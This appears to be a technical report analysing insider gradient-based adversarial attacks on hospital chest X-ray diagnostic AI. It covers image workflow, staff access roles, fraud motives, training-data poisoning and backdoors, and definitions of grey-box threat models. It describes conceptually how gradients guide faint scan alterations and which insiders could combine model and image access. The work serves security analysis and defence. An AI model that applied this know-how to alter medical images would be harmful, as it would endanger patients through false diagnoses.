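# Insider gradient attacks on hospital diagnostic AI under a grey-box threat model

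## The diagnostic model, the image it reads and the gradient

In an insider gradient attack on a diagnostic AI model, an insider deliberately alters a medical scan using the gradient, a calculation of how the model's output responds to each pixel. An insider is someone who misuses the access their job gives them to the model, its images or its infrastructure, such as a radiographer, the administrator of the image archive or an engineer who maintains the server. The gradient can help the insider find a change too faint for a radiologist to notice that still makes the model classify a collapsed lung as healthy, or a healthy one as collapsed. A threat model describes what an attacker knows and can do. In a grey-box threat model, the attacker knows only part of the system.

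### From the scanner to the report

The chest X-ray is a convenient example because it is the most common imaging examination in the world and one of the most studied in medical AI, according to *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2025). *Securing Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS)* (Cawthra, Hodges and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual route of an X-ray through a hospital. A clinician orders the examination, and staff schedule it in the radiology information system (RIS), the software that manages the department's orders and worklists. The radiographer takes the X-ray, checks it, may add notes, and sends it to the PACS, the hospital's image archive and distribution system. A radiologist later opens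 it at a viewing workstation and interprets it.

Hospital systems use two standards to send data to each other. DICOM is both a file format for medical images and the protocol that scanners, archives and viewers use to exchange them. HL7 covers text messages between clinical systems, such as orders and patient details.

The AI analyses the image after it reaches the archive and before the radiologist reads it. A 2026 consultation draft of the Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)* describes how this should work in British hospitals. The radiographer triggers the analysis by marking the examination as complete in the RIS. The AI platform, a separate system that runs one or more algorithms, takes the image from the PACS, analyses it, holds it temporarily and then deletes it. The platform sends its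 findings to the PACS as DICOM objects and to the RIS as an HL7 message. A further message marks the analysis as complete and moves the examination onto the reporting worklist, the queue from which radiologists take their cases. If the software has found something urgent, such as a bleed in the brain, the examination can move up the queue. The radiologist still writes the report and is legally responsible for it.

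Under the draft, the AI result should be on the PACS before the radiologist starts to read. This is sensible for workflow, but it means a wrong result is also there at the first look. The draft warns of anchoring bias, the tendency to stay close to the first opinion one meets, and so favors AI markings that trainees can switch off.

Hospitals install these systems differently. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) studied a commercial chest X-ray system in routine use at a teaching hospital in Mardin, Türkiye. The system processed X-rays automatically and returned its findings a median of four minutes after the exposure. The findings appeared only in the emergency department's image viewer, not on the radiologists' reporting workstations. A false result would therefore have reached the emergency physician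 first, and no radiologist would have been looking at the same output.

By the end of this route, the PACS has the archived X-ray and the AI platform has held a temporary copy. If the platform returns its markings as a "secondary capture", the PACS also stores a second image with the markings permanently fixed in the pixels.

The AI software briefly holds one more version of the image, the only one the model computes on. This version usually has much less detail than the archived file. *Building RadiologyNET*, a paper on annotating a large hospital image database, reports that raw DICOM images hold 12 to 16 bits per pixel, or 4,096 to 65,536 possible shades of grey. Most machine-learning software is designed for 8 bits, or 256 shades. The image also has fewer pixels, because X-ray machines record at far higher resolution than developers normally use for training, as Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues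 note. They compared models at 224 × 224, 512 × 512 and 1024 × 1024 pixels. The middle size gave the best balance of accuracy and computation, and the largest rarely improved accuracy, so developers have little reason to feed a model the full image.

This conversion shrinks the image and rounds its values before they reach the model, so an alteration to the archived file may not survive intact. An attacker who knows the model therefore does not necessarily know the whole system, which also includes the conversion.

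### What the classifier computes

The converted X-ray is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A neural image classifier turns this grid into one number for each finding it covers, using a long series of multiplications and additions with simple non-linear steps in between. The weights are the learned numbers that determine what the classifier computes. The mid-sized models in the comparison by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues have 86 to 89 million parameters, nearly all of them weights. The parameters are stored in an ordinary file, and anyone who has that file and knows the architecture (the arrangement of the layers) can run the model on another computer.

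The number that comes out for a finding is its score, and a higher score means stronger evidence that the finding is present. A function called the sigmoid squeezes the score s into a probability p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Chest X-ray models commonly do this separately for each finding, because one patient can have both fluid around the lung and a collapsed lung. A decision threshold then turns each probability into a yes or a no. The Mardin system gave each of eight findings a confidence value from 1 to 100. The manufacturer had fixed the threshold at 50, and values above it counted as positive. Damar and Yaman could not obtain the values at or below 50.

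The loss measures how far an output is from the correct answer. For a yes-or-no finding, the usual choice is cross-entropy, which equals −ln p if the finding is present and −ln(1 − p) if it is absent. The loss is near zero when the model is confident and correct, and large when it is confident but wrong.

A toy model with three pixels shows all of this. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). To get the score, the model multiplies each pixel's brightness by its weight, adds the results and subtracts 2. With pixels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and weights of 2, −1 and 3, the score is 0.4 − 0.5 + 2.7 − 2 = 0.6. The probability is about 0.65, which is above a threshold of 0.5, so the model reports the finding as present. The loss is 0.44 if the patient has the finding and 1.04 if not.

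### Two gradients

During training, the developer's software calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The list of these rates of change is the weight gradient. The software uses it to improve the model, moving each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process over many images. After training, the weights normally stay fixed until the next version.

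The input gradient measures how fast the model's loss or score changes as each pixel of the image changes, with the weights held fixed. From here on, "gradient" alone means the input gradient.

In the toy model both come from short formulas. Write y for the correct answer, 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. The loss then changes with a pixel at the rate (p − y) × weight, and with a weight at the rate (p − y) × pixel. For a patient who has the finding:

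| Pixel | Brightness | Weight | Input gradient of the loss | Weight gradient of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 | −0.71 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | +0.35 | −0.18 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 3 | −1.06 | −0.32 |

The third pixel has the largest input gradient. Brightening it by 0.01 raises the score from 0.60 to 0.63 and lowers the loss by about 0.01, which matches the prediction in the table. Brightening the second pixel lowers the score and raises the loss. The size of each gradient entry shows how strongly that pixel affects the loss, and the sign shows whether brightening the pixel raises or lowers it.

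A real network takes in far more pixels (262,144 for a 512 × 512 image), and its non-linear steps make the gradient differ from one scan to the next. The calculation still takes little computing, because back-propagation, the standard method, works backwards through the layers from the output and gives the value for every pixel in a single pass. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used one such pass to draw a saliency map, a picture of which pixels influenced the output. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) teaches the same technique as a way to inspect a model. An engineer who computes gradients on a hospital's model may therefore be doing ordinary work, so the calculation alone is a poor sign of misuse.

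### What a clinical user receives

Clinical staff do not normally receive a gradient. Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues (2026) complain in *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* that most chest X-ray classifiers return a probability with no explicit evidence for it. Commercial products often add visual aids. For example, Lunit Insight CXR, described in *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, marks suspect areas on a second copy of the X-ray, names the abnormality, and adds a heat map and a likelihood between 1 and 100 percent.

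A heat map usually contains much less information than a gradient, though the two can look alike. Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods for making heat maps, takes gradients with respect to the feature maps of a late layer, which are small grids of intermediate results, rather than with respect to the pixels. It then averages the gradients, combines the feature maps into one picture and discards the negative part. *Introduction to Computer Vision* explains that the result is a coarse map that software can enlarge to fit the image. This map shows roughly where the evidence lies, but not the effect of brightening or darkening a particular pixel. A raw saliency map is closer to the pixel gradient, but it lacks the signs if the software displays only magnitudes.

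Computing the exact gradient normally requires the weights, because back-propagation uses them at every layer. In the toy formula, too, the input gradient contains the weight. An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient from many of the model's outputs, or compute a gradient on a surrogate model, a different model whose weights the attacker has. Both methods are approximate, and how well estimation works depends on the form of the output. For example, a user of the Mardin system who altered an X-ray with a negative result would have seen no number change unless the value crossed 50.

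### Adversarial images and the perturbation budget

An adversarial image is a scan that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that the model gives a wrong output. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, put the definition in symbols. Let x be the original image, δ the alteration, y the correct answer and f the model. The altered image x + δ is adversarial if

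f(x + δ) ≠ y and d(x, x + δ) ≤ ε

where d measures the distance between the two images and ε is the perturbation budget. With the measure of distance that the survey mainly uses, ε is the largest change allowed to any single pixel. On the 8-bit scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 2 lets a pixel of brightness 120 end up anywhere from 118 to 122. Every pixel may use the whole of its allowance.

The budget is only a proxy for invisibility, because whether a radiologist would notice a given ε depends on the image, the screen and where the changes fall. ε is also hard to interpret without its scale. Researchers usually state it for the converted copy that the model receives. If the conversion spreads the shades evenly, one step on the 8-bit scale corresponds to 16 steps in a 12-bit archived file.

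Random noise of the same size as an adversarial change rarely has the same effect. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) brought the problem to medicine's attention in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They stress that adversarial changes are not random and occupy only a small part of the space of possible changes, which is why the gradient is valuable to an attacker. They built classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma, and attacked all three successfully. Part of their concern was that someone who only submits images could sway the output without access to the model or the computers that host it. An insider may have access to the model and those computers too.

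Altering the input to a finished model in this way is called evasion, one of several kinds of attack in NIST's (2025) taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data, or in some versions the model itself, before the model is used on patients. In model theft, or extraction, the attacker tries to recover the model's weights or architecture, often by sending it many queries. Privacy attacks reveal information about the training data, such as whether it included a particular patient's scan. An attacker may combine these attacks, for example by using a stolen copy of the model to compute gradients for evasion.

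The same taxonomy sorts attackers by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture, weights and training data. A black-box attacker can submit inputs and see outputs but knows little or nothing else. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the system, though researchers disagree about what that knowledge includes.

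## Which hospital staff can reach what

An insider is someone who has legitimate access through their job and misuses it on purpose. This excludes people who break in and staff who make honest mistakes. An insider may work for any employer, not only the hospital.

### Hard cases

An outsider who logs in with a radiologist's stolen password gains all the radiologist's powers and can look like an insider to the hospital, but isn't one, because no job gave them the access. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that attackers got in by abusing credentials in 11 percent of health-care breaches. Outsiders may also get in through a vendor. According to INCIBE's *Data Breach at NYC Health + Hospitals* (2026), an intruder copied files from the largest municipal health system in the United States, possibly after a security breach at a vendor. That intruder was an outsider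 unless someone at the vendor helped on purpose.

A careless employee has legitimate access but does not misuse it deliberately. In May 2026, during an approved study at Loma Linda University Health, someone inadvertently uploaded a file of patient information to an outside AI platform (Healthcare Facilities Today, *Loma Linda University Health Experiences Data Breach via AI Tool*, 2026). Similarly, a researcher could use gradients to make adversarial images for an authorized test and accidentally leave one in the clinical archive.

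Some employees knowingly break a rule but mean no harm, such as those who email work files to a personal account so they can continue at home. Verizon (2026) counts this as misuse of privileges, with convenience as the motive. These employees are also insiders under the definition, since they break the rule on purpose. But convenience is an unlikely motive for making an adversarial X-ray, and a gradient attack also requires an intent to mislead.

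A vendor's remote engineer is an insider if they misuse access that the vendor's contract gives them. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on the security of health-care AI, uses "insiders" more narrowly, for practitioners (clinicians, nurses and others who work near the point of care), and lists cloud providers and researchers as separate adversaries. The broader definition is more useful for gradient attacks because the people with the most direct access to the model's weights often work for a vendor.

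A research fellow can be an insider for as long as the appointment lasts. The fellow may only have a research copy of the model, not the deployed version that produces results for patients. If the two have the same weights, they also have the same gradients. A fellow who leaves but whose old account still works no longer has legitimate access, and is in the same position as an outsider with a stolen password. News reports often use "insider" more loosely. UpGuard's *Weill Cornell Medicine Identifies Insider Breach* (2026) uses the term for a case involving a former employee and the records of 516 patients. Under the stricter definition, that person was an insider only if they still had the job when they opened the records.

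The last hard case is staff at another hospital in a federated learning project, in which several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their images. Staff at each hospital may receive the shared model as part of their work, and anyone who misuses it is an insider with respect to that model, though not to the other hospitals' archives. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) likewise assumes that an attacker at one hospital can manipulate its data and its updates to the model, but cannot inspect the other hospitals' datasets. Such an attacker could compute gradients on the shared model, but would need help to put an altered scan into another hospital's archive.

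### Roles and powers

An insider needs two things to carry out a gradient attack: gradients from either the deployed model or a surrogate, and a way to get the altered image to the deployed model. The table below shows who can usually do what in a hospital that buys its diagnostic AI from a vendor. The entries are inferences from what each job involves and how the systems work, and hospitals will differ. "Working copies" are the AI platform's temporary copies of scans.

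| Role | Read weights | Compute gradients | See scores | See saliency maps | Write images | Read logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | No | No | Often | Often, as coarse heat maps | Rarely | No |
| Technologist (radiographer) | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, new scans | No |
| PACS administrator | No | No | If the PACS stores them | If the PACS stores them | Yes, including old scans | Archive logs |
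| Machine-learning engineer | If the hospital hosts the model | If they have the weights | Yes | Yes | Working copies | Model server logs |
| Clinical researcher | Research copies | On research copies | On research copies | On research copies | Research archive only | Rarely |
| Vendor's engineer | Yes | Yes | With remote access | With remote access | Working copies, with remote access | Vendor platform logs |
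| Cloud provider's staff | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly, working copies | Infrastructure logs |

Even within one department, a radiologist may see different outputs from different AI tools. *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a radiologist opening a chest CT scan. One AI tool writes its findings into the PACS, another posts a risk score in its own worklist, and a third requires a separate login.

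Clinical staff usually have access to images but not to the model's weights. Radiographers create scans and send them to the archive, and PACS administrators can correct or replace files already there, but neither needs the weights for this work. Engineers may need the weights to install, update or test a model, but they rarely have a reason to write to the clinical archive. One person therefore seldom has both kinds of access, though this results from how hospitals divide their work and is not necessarily a security measure.

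The most important exception is probably the AI platform, which holds both the weights and the working copies. An engineer who administers the platform might be able to alter a working copy without any rights over the PACS. The radiologist would then see a wrong AI result beside the unaltered X-ray from the archive.

Cloud hosting raises a similar problem, because the provider's staff may control the machines that hold both. Chang and colleagues write that researchers typically treat such providers as "honest-but-curious", meaning they run the service correctly but may try to learn private information from it. This assumption addresses patient privacy and excludes the possibility that the provider alters images.

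Hospitals that build their own models also weaken the division. Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR, CARPL.ai Announce Collaboration* (October 2026) reported that two companies would let health-care providers fine-tune and deploy their own radiology models. A hosted service like this need not give customers the weights. But a radiologist who trains a model on the hospital's own computers, and also works with its clinical images, could both compute an alteration and send the altered scan. Two people can also combine their access, as Chang and colleagues point out. For example, an engineer could compute the alteration and a radiographer could send the scan.

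### What health-care workers think is feasible

Chang and colleagues sorted adversaries into seven groups: patients, practitioners, cloud providers, outside organizations such as insurers, researchers, rival companies and cybercriminals. They then asked 106 health-care workers in the United States how realistic these threats seemed. They recruited the workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and the survey took about 15 minutes.

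One question asked how feasible it would be for each kind of adversary to obtain certain capabilities on their own. The scale ran from 1 ("nearly impossible") to 7 ("very feasible"), so 4 is the midpoint. These are the average ratings for four of the seven groups:

| Capability | Practitioner | Researcher | Cloud provider | Cybercriminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access or alter training data | 4.78 | 4.10 | 4.92 | 5.14 |
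| Directly access the model's parameters or architecture | 3.25 | 3.75 | 4.69 | 4.94 |
| Alter the data the model reads | 4.58 | 4.34 | 4.53 | 5.18 |
| Obtain the AI's recommendations | 5.65 | 5.13 | 4.75 | 5.32 |
| See explanations of those recommendations | 5.09 | 5.18 | 4.82 | 4.88 |

For practitioners, altering the model's input scored 4.58 and direct access to the model 3.25. This gap of 1.33 points is by far the largest among the seven groups, and it is consistent with practitioners having easier access to images than to the model's weights. For cloud providers, the two ratings were almost equal.

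But the survey is weak evidence about actual access. Only one respondent (0.9 percent) was an IT administrator. Nurses made up 24.5 percent, pharmacists and managers 15.1 percent each, and physicians 12.3 percent. Relatively few had come across AI in medical imaging, and most probably had little reason to know who can open a weights file. The question also combined parameters with architecture. A model's architecture may be public when its weights are secret, so the 3.25 figure may overstate how feasible respondents thought it was to get the weights.

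Respondents to the survey also judged how realistic particular scenarios were. The only scenario about practitioners was insurance fraud through phantom billing (charging for services the patient never received). The survey had no question about staff who alter scans to mislead a model.

### The insider who poisons training data

A radiographer who can't access the model's weights may still be able to poison the data that developers use to train the next model. Abtahi lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators among the possible attackers of this kind. They can add bad samples through their normal work, but they have no access to the model's code, the training computers or privileged controls.

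Abtahi reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health-care model, typically with a success rate of 60 percent or more. Abtahi also concluded that success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the dataset. In one hypothetical example, an insider adds about 250 images to a training set of a million, and the model starts to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. The paper's eight attack scenarios are also hypothetical, and its estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months is a projection.

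Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, tested poisoning on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They put a small black mark on some of the training images and labeled those images with a disease of their choice, to create a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model report that disease whenever the mark appears. With a mark of 3 × 3 pixels, the poisoned model at its best reported the disease with at least 90 percent confidence in 99.8 percent of marked X-rays from patients who did not have it. A model trained on clean data did so for 27 percent. On unmarked X-rays the poisoned model did about as well as the clean one, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not have revealed the backdoor.

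But Nwadike and colleagues marked 40 percent of the training images, far more than a few hundred. Their experiment shows that a backdoor can work in a chest X-ray model, without showing that one radiographer could plant it.

A poisoner needs no gradient but must get images into the training set before the model is trained. Staff at a hospital that buys a finished model may have no way to do this. A gradient attack normally alters one scan at a time, whereas a poisoned model can repeat the same error for as long as it is in use. With a backdoor like the one Nwadike and colleagues built, the attacker must also mark a patient's scan later, because the model misreads only marked images.

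### Motives

Researchers mention fraud more than any other motive. Chang and colleagues suggest that practitioners might manipulate a model's output to justify unnecessary tests and treatments, or to support phantom billing. They cite a US Department of Justice action against 193 people, 76 of them doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, over schemes that caused $1.6 billion in actual losses. Nwadike and colleagues cite an estimate that fraud makes up 3 to 15 percent of the $3.3 trillion the United States spends on health care each year, or roughly $100 billion to $500 billion.

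These sums show that some medical staff will falsify records for money, but not that anyone needs an adversarial image to do it. Phantom billing, for example, may not need a scan at all.

An attacker's motive affects which error they want. A practitioner who hopes to bill for an unnecessary procedure wants a false positive, a finding the patient does not have. An insurer trying to avoid paying for treatment wants a false negative. Chang and colleagues think that organizations such as insurers may have the strongest financial incentive. These organizations typically have little access to the models, so they are more likely to work with someone who has it. Nwadike and colleagues add companies seeking approval for a drug or device, which could gain if an attack changed the number of patients recorded as having a disease.

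Other motives are more personal or political. Abtahi lists harm to particular groups of patients, sabotage of an institution, damage to a competitor and ideological hostility. In Verizon's data on breaches by people who misused their access, across all industries, the motive was a grudge in only 4 percent of cases, compared with convenience in 60 percent and money in 33 percent. These people mishandled or stole data, though, and someone who wants to cause a wrong diagnosis may have different motives.

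### Insiders in breach statistics

The 2026 Verizon report covers 1,438 confirmed data breaches in health care, from a dataset covering October 2024 to November 2025. Internal actors were behind about 270 of them (19 percent), and external actors were behind the other 81 percent.

Most of these internal actors were probably not insiders in the sense used here. Verizon notes in its finance chapter that internal breaches are mainly accidental, and it calls staff mistakes a chronic problem in health care. The usual mistakes are sending data to the wrong person, losing a device and leaving a database open to the internet. Verizon identified the type of error in 186 health-care breaches. If staff made all those errors, about two thirds of the internal breaches were accidents. Across all industries, privilege misuse accounted for just under 4 percent of breaches, down from a peak of nearly 8 percent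 in the 2024 report.

Dissent (2018), in *Verizon 2018 Protected Health Information Data Breach Report*, quotes Verizon's earlier finding that insiders were involved in 58 percent of 1,368 health-care incidents. At the time, Verizon called health care the only industry in which internal actors were the biggest threat. The drop from 58 to 19 percent may not mean that staff became more honest or careful, because the older figure covers all incidents and the newer one only confirmed breaches, the organizations supplying the data have changed, and the share of internal cases falls automatically when outside attacks such as ransomware increase.

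The trend may also have reversed since Verizon's data ended. *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026), from the US Identity Theft Resource Center, reports a surge in malicious insiders across all sectors in the first half of 2026. The center counted 281 data compromises in health care from all causes.

None of these figures measures how often insiders alter scans. Verizon defines a breach as an incident in which an unauthorized party is confirmed to have received data. If an insider changed an X-ray without sharing it with an unauthorized party, the change would count as an incident but not a breach, and only if someone noticed it.

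Two cases from late 2026 involved hospital staff and AI but were not gradient attacks. In one, people working on radiology AI research at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York entered patient information into AI tools without the patients' permission and against the institution's privacy policies. *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026) reports that the data included record numbers, examination dates and diagnoses, but not patients' names. The institution learned of this on September 6 and published a notice on November 5. It suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted and said it had found no evidence of unauthorized access.

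The other case was at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore, where an employee used an unauthorized AI tool (Colon, 2026, *Johns Hopkins data exposure caused by employee using unauthorized AI tool*). The employee uploaded a spreadsheet with patients' names, treatment dates and medications to a public service, according to *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026). The hospital discovered this in an internal review, told the employee to delete the file and asked the company behind the tool to do the same. It notified 3,182 patients (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*).

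In both cases, staff misused their legitimate access to data by giving patient information to AI tools, apparently to get work done. Neither case was an attack on a model, and there is no sign that anyone altered a scan or tried to change a diagnosis.

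## What a grey-box threat model assumes

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. A complete one for an insider gradient attack might describe an engineer who has the deployed model's weights but not the software that converts X-rays for it. The engineer wants the model to report a collapsed lung as healthy, and can alter one archived X-ray, once, by at most two steps per pixel on the 8-bit scale. Changing any of these details makes the attack easier or harder. Researchers often replace most of them with a single term, such as "grey-box", which they do not all use in the same way.

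The current edition of NIST's taxonomy (March 2025) treats an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge separately. An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, extract private information, or violate the system's integrity by making it perform wrongly, such as by misreading a scan. Of the six capabilities the taxonomy lists, the two that matter most here are control over the data that the trained model reads, which every evasion attack needs, and the ability to query the model. The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box describe the attacker's knowledge, so none of them implies that the attacker can alter a scan.

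Abtahi's threat model for a hospital insider who poisons training data is a good example of a complete one. It covers what the insider can and cannot do, what they may want and how much they know. It assumes they know only in general terms what kinds of model the hospital uses.

### Competing definitions

Researchers agree that grey-box lies between white-box and black-box, but they disagree about what the attacker lacks. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Attention and Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Li, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) test defenses for general image classifiers. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* (Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2022) studies whether the invisible watermarks that can authenticate medical images also mislead diagnostic models.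 *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues from a risk-management perspective that most organizations have no immediate need for attack-resistant models. The table also includes definitions from the two surveys of medical AI by Chang and colleagues and Dong and colleagues.

| Source | What the grey-box attacker has | What the attacker lacks |
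|---|---|---|
| Apostolidis and Papakostas | The architecture | The weights |
| Li and colleagues | The original network and the defense method | The weights of the defended model |
| Guo and colleagues | The architecture and the weights | Knowledge of the defense |
| Chang and colleagues | Partial knowledge, such as the model family or the preprocessing, and possibly a surrogate model | Complete access to the internals |
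| Raff and colleagues | Some information and limited interaction with the system | The remaining details |
| Dong and colleagues | Full access to the model while training a program that makes adversarial images | Any need for access when using that program |

Guo and colleagues and Li and colleagues define grey-box in nearly opposite ways. Guo's attacker has the weights but does not know about the defense, while Li's attacker knows the defense but not the weights it produced. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) follows Guo's usage. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019), which tests a defense based on JPEG compression, divides grey-box into grades. Its "moderate" attacker knows the architecture and the defense's settings but not the weights or the training procedure, so it must train substitute models. The paper describes this scenario as realistic because many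 applications take an existing architecture and learn new weights for their own task.

NIST describes grey-box as a range and gives two examples. In one, the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. In the other, the attacker may "know the model and its parameters but not the training data". Only the second attacker can compute exact gradients. After training, the gradient is calculated from the weights, the image and the correct answer, as in the toy formula (p − y) × weight, without using the training data.

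NIST adds two other common assumptions, that the attacker has data resembling the training data and knows the feature representation (the form in which data reach the model). It mentions health care as a field where the second assumption can matter.

The meaning of white-box is unsettled too. NIST's general definition includes knowledge of the training data, but its section on evasion requires only knowledge of the architecture and parameters. An engineer who has the weights but no training data is therefore a grey-box attacker under the general definition and a white-box attacker under the evasion one. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) defines white-box attacks as requiring the training data, but mainly studies "white-box" attacks that do not require all of it, because medical datasets are often restricted. Raff and colleagues give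 their white-box attacker both a copy of the training data and knowledge of any defenses.

A black-box attacker may query the model under NIST's definition but not under Li's. Dong and colleagues avoid this confusion by calling attackers "black-box" if they can send a limited number of queries and "no-box" if they can send none.

### The same experiment under different names

Papers give similar attacks different names, which affects how to read their results. Guo and colleagues made adversarial images on an ordinary ResNet-50 image network and tested them on ResNet-50 networks that they had retrained on transformed pictures, such as JPEG-compressed ones. They called this a black-box attack because the attacker did not have the retrained weights. Li and colleagues made adversarial images on a ResNet-101 and tested them on versions of ResNet-101 protected by various defenses, but they called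 this a grey-box attack.

The two designs are much the same. Li's attacker is also supposed to know which defense is in use, but in both papers the images were made on the ordinary network, apparently without using this knowledge. Li and colleagues use "black-box" to mean an attack with images made on a different architecture, ResNet-152.

Guo and colleagues are not entirely consistent either. In a later experiment, they gave the attacker the retrained networks and hid only the transformations applied at test time. They call this grey-box in the heading, but when discussing the results they describe some of the defenses as fairly robust "in the white-box setting".

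Medical papers also use these labels inconsistently. Apostolidis and Papakostas present their watermarking attack as black-box, but Dong and colleagues list it as no-box. *When Background Matters* (2026), which studies models that take a medical image and a written question, describes its attacker as black-box. But this attacker knows the common preprocessing steps and has surrogate models, which fits Chang and colleagues' description of grey-box. The radiology paper *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (October 2026) uses only the categories white-box and black-box, and classes attacks transferred from another model as black-box.

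Two success rates labeled "grey-box" may come from quite different attacks. It is safer to ignore the label and check which model the researchers used to make the adversarial images, which model they attacked, and how the two differed.

### How an attacker with gradients can still be grey-box

In a grey-box gradient attack, the attacker either has the deployed model's exact gradient but cannot see other parts of the system, or approximates the gradient using a related copy of the model. The first case resembles a white-box attack, because an attacker who can compute the exact gradient normally has the model's weights.

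A hospital converts an archived X-ray before feeding it to the model. If g is the conversion and h is the model, the system computes h(g(x)) for an archived X-ray x. An attacker who has only h knows exactly how the score responds to the converted image, but not how the converted image responds to the archived one. For example, if g shrinks the X-ray by averaging each block of four pixels into one, brightening a single archived pixel by 0.04 brightens the converted pixel by only 0.01. If g also rounds brightness to the nearest 0.1, a converted pixel that has gone from 0.20 to 0.21 returns to 0.20, and the change never reaches the model.

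The decision threshold may be hidden as well. In the toy model from earlier, the original image has a probability of 0.65. An attacker who assumes a threshold of 0.5 might alter the image until the probability is 0.48 and expect a negative result. If the hospital has set the threshold at 0.3, the system still reports the finding. The system may also include a companion model that has to agree with the first, or an input check that rejects unusual images, and the gradient of h does not describe either of them. Logs affect only whether someone can later trace what happened, not whether the altered image works.

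Guo and colleagues call this situation grey-box, and in their experiments hidden transformations blocked many attacks that otherwise nearly always worked. But an insider is better placed than most attackers to learn how the conversion works, and would then be a white-box attacker for the purpose of computing gradients. Guo and colleagues wanted transformations that would be hard to attack even if the attacker knew them. NIST warns that researchers have a history of testing defenses against weak attackers, and that stronger attacks later broke those defenses. A hospital should therefore be cautious about relying on a secret conversion.

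Under one reading of grey-box access, the attacker computes an approximate gradient from a surrogate model close to the deployed one, such as an earlier version or a research copy with different weights. The gradient is exact for the surrogate, and the attacker hopes that the deployed model will respond similarly. How close the surrogate is to the deployed model therefore matters more than what it is called. The definitions from Apostolidis and Papakostas and from Li and colleagues fit this reading, as does the moderate grade in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*.

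Attacks in the two situations can fail for different reasons. An attacker who has exact gradients but cannot see the rest of the system can check privately that the model misreads the altered image, but something outside the model may still spoil the attack. An attacker who has only a related copy cannot be sure how the model itself will respond. An insider may face both problems if the weights are old and the conversion is unknown.

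### A checklist of knowledge and powers

In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) proposed replacing the labels with four questions: which input features the attacker can read (features), what they know about the learning algorithm and its parameters (algorithms), which training examples they have (instances), and which features they can change (leverage). The framework also records limits on the attacker's resources, such as the number of queries. NIST cites it as a way to classify grey-box attacks.

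One of their motivating examples was a commercial malware detector, which may combine a public architecture with private training data and a mixture of known and secret features. A single overall level of partial knowledge can't describe an attacker on such a system. The same is true in a hospital, where someone may know the architecture from a published paper and the threshold from the user manual, but nothing about the conversion.

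The table below adapts the questions to diagnostic imaging and applies them to four cases. The entries are inferences that assume each person has only the access their job usually gives them.

| Question | Engineer with the weights but not the preprocessing | Researcher with last year's version | Radiologist who sees saliency maps | Federated partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed weights? | Yes | No, last year's | No | If all hospitals use one shared model |
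| Architecture? | Yes | Probably | Perhaps, if published | Yes |
| Training data? | Usually not | Perhaps some | No | Their own hospital's share |
| Preprocessing? | No | Last year's | No | Probably |
| Threshold? | Perhaps | Last year's | Perhaps | Their own hospital's |
| Deployed model's outputs? | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Only at their own hospital |
| Private trials? | On the model, but not the whole system | On the old version | Only on a surrogate | On their own copy |
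| Alter the image the model reads? | Perhaps a working copy | No | Rarely | Not at another hospital |
| Gradient? | Exact for the model | Approximate | None without a surrogate | Exact or approximate |

The engineer is a grey-box attacker under Guo and colleagues' definition and a white-box attacker under NIST's definition for evasion. How useful the engineer's knowledge is depends on where they can alter the image. An alteration to the archived file has to survive the unknown conversion. If the engineer can write to the converted copy, the conversion no longer matters, and the attack is white-box in practice.

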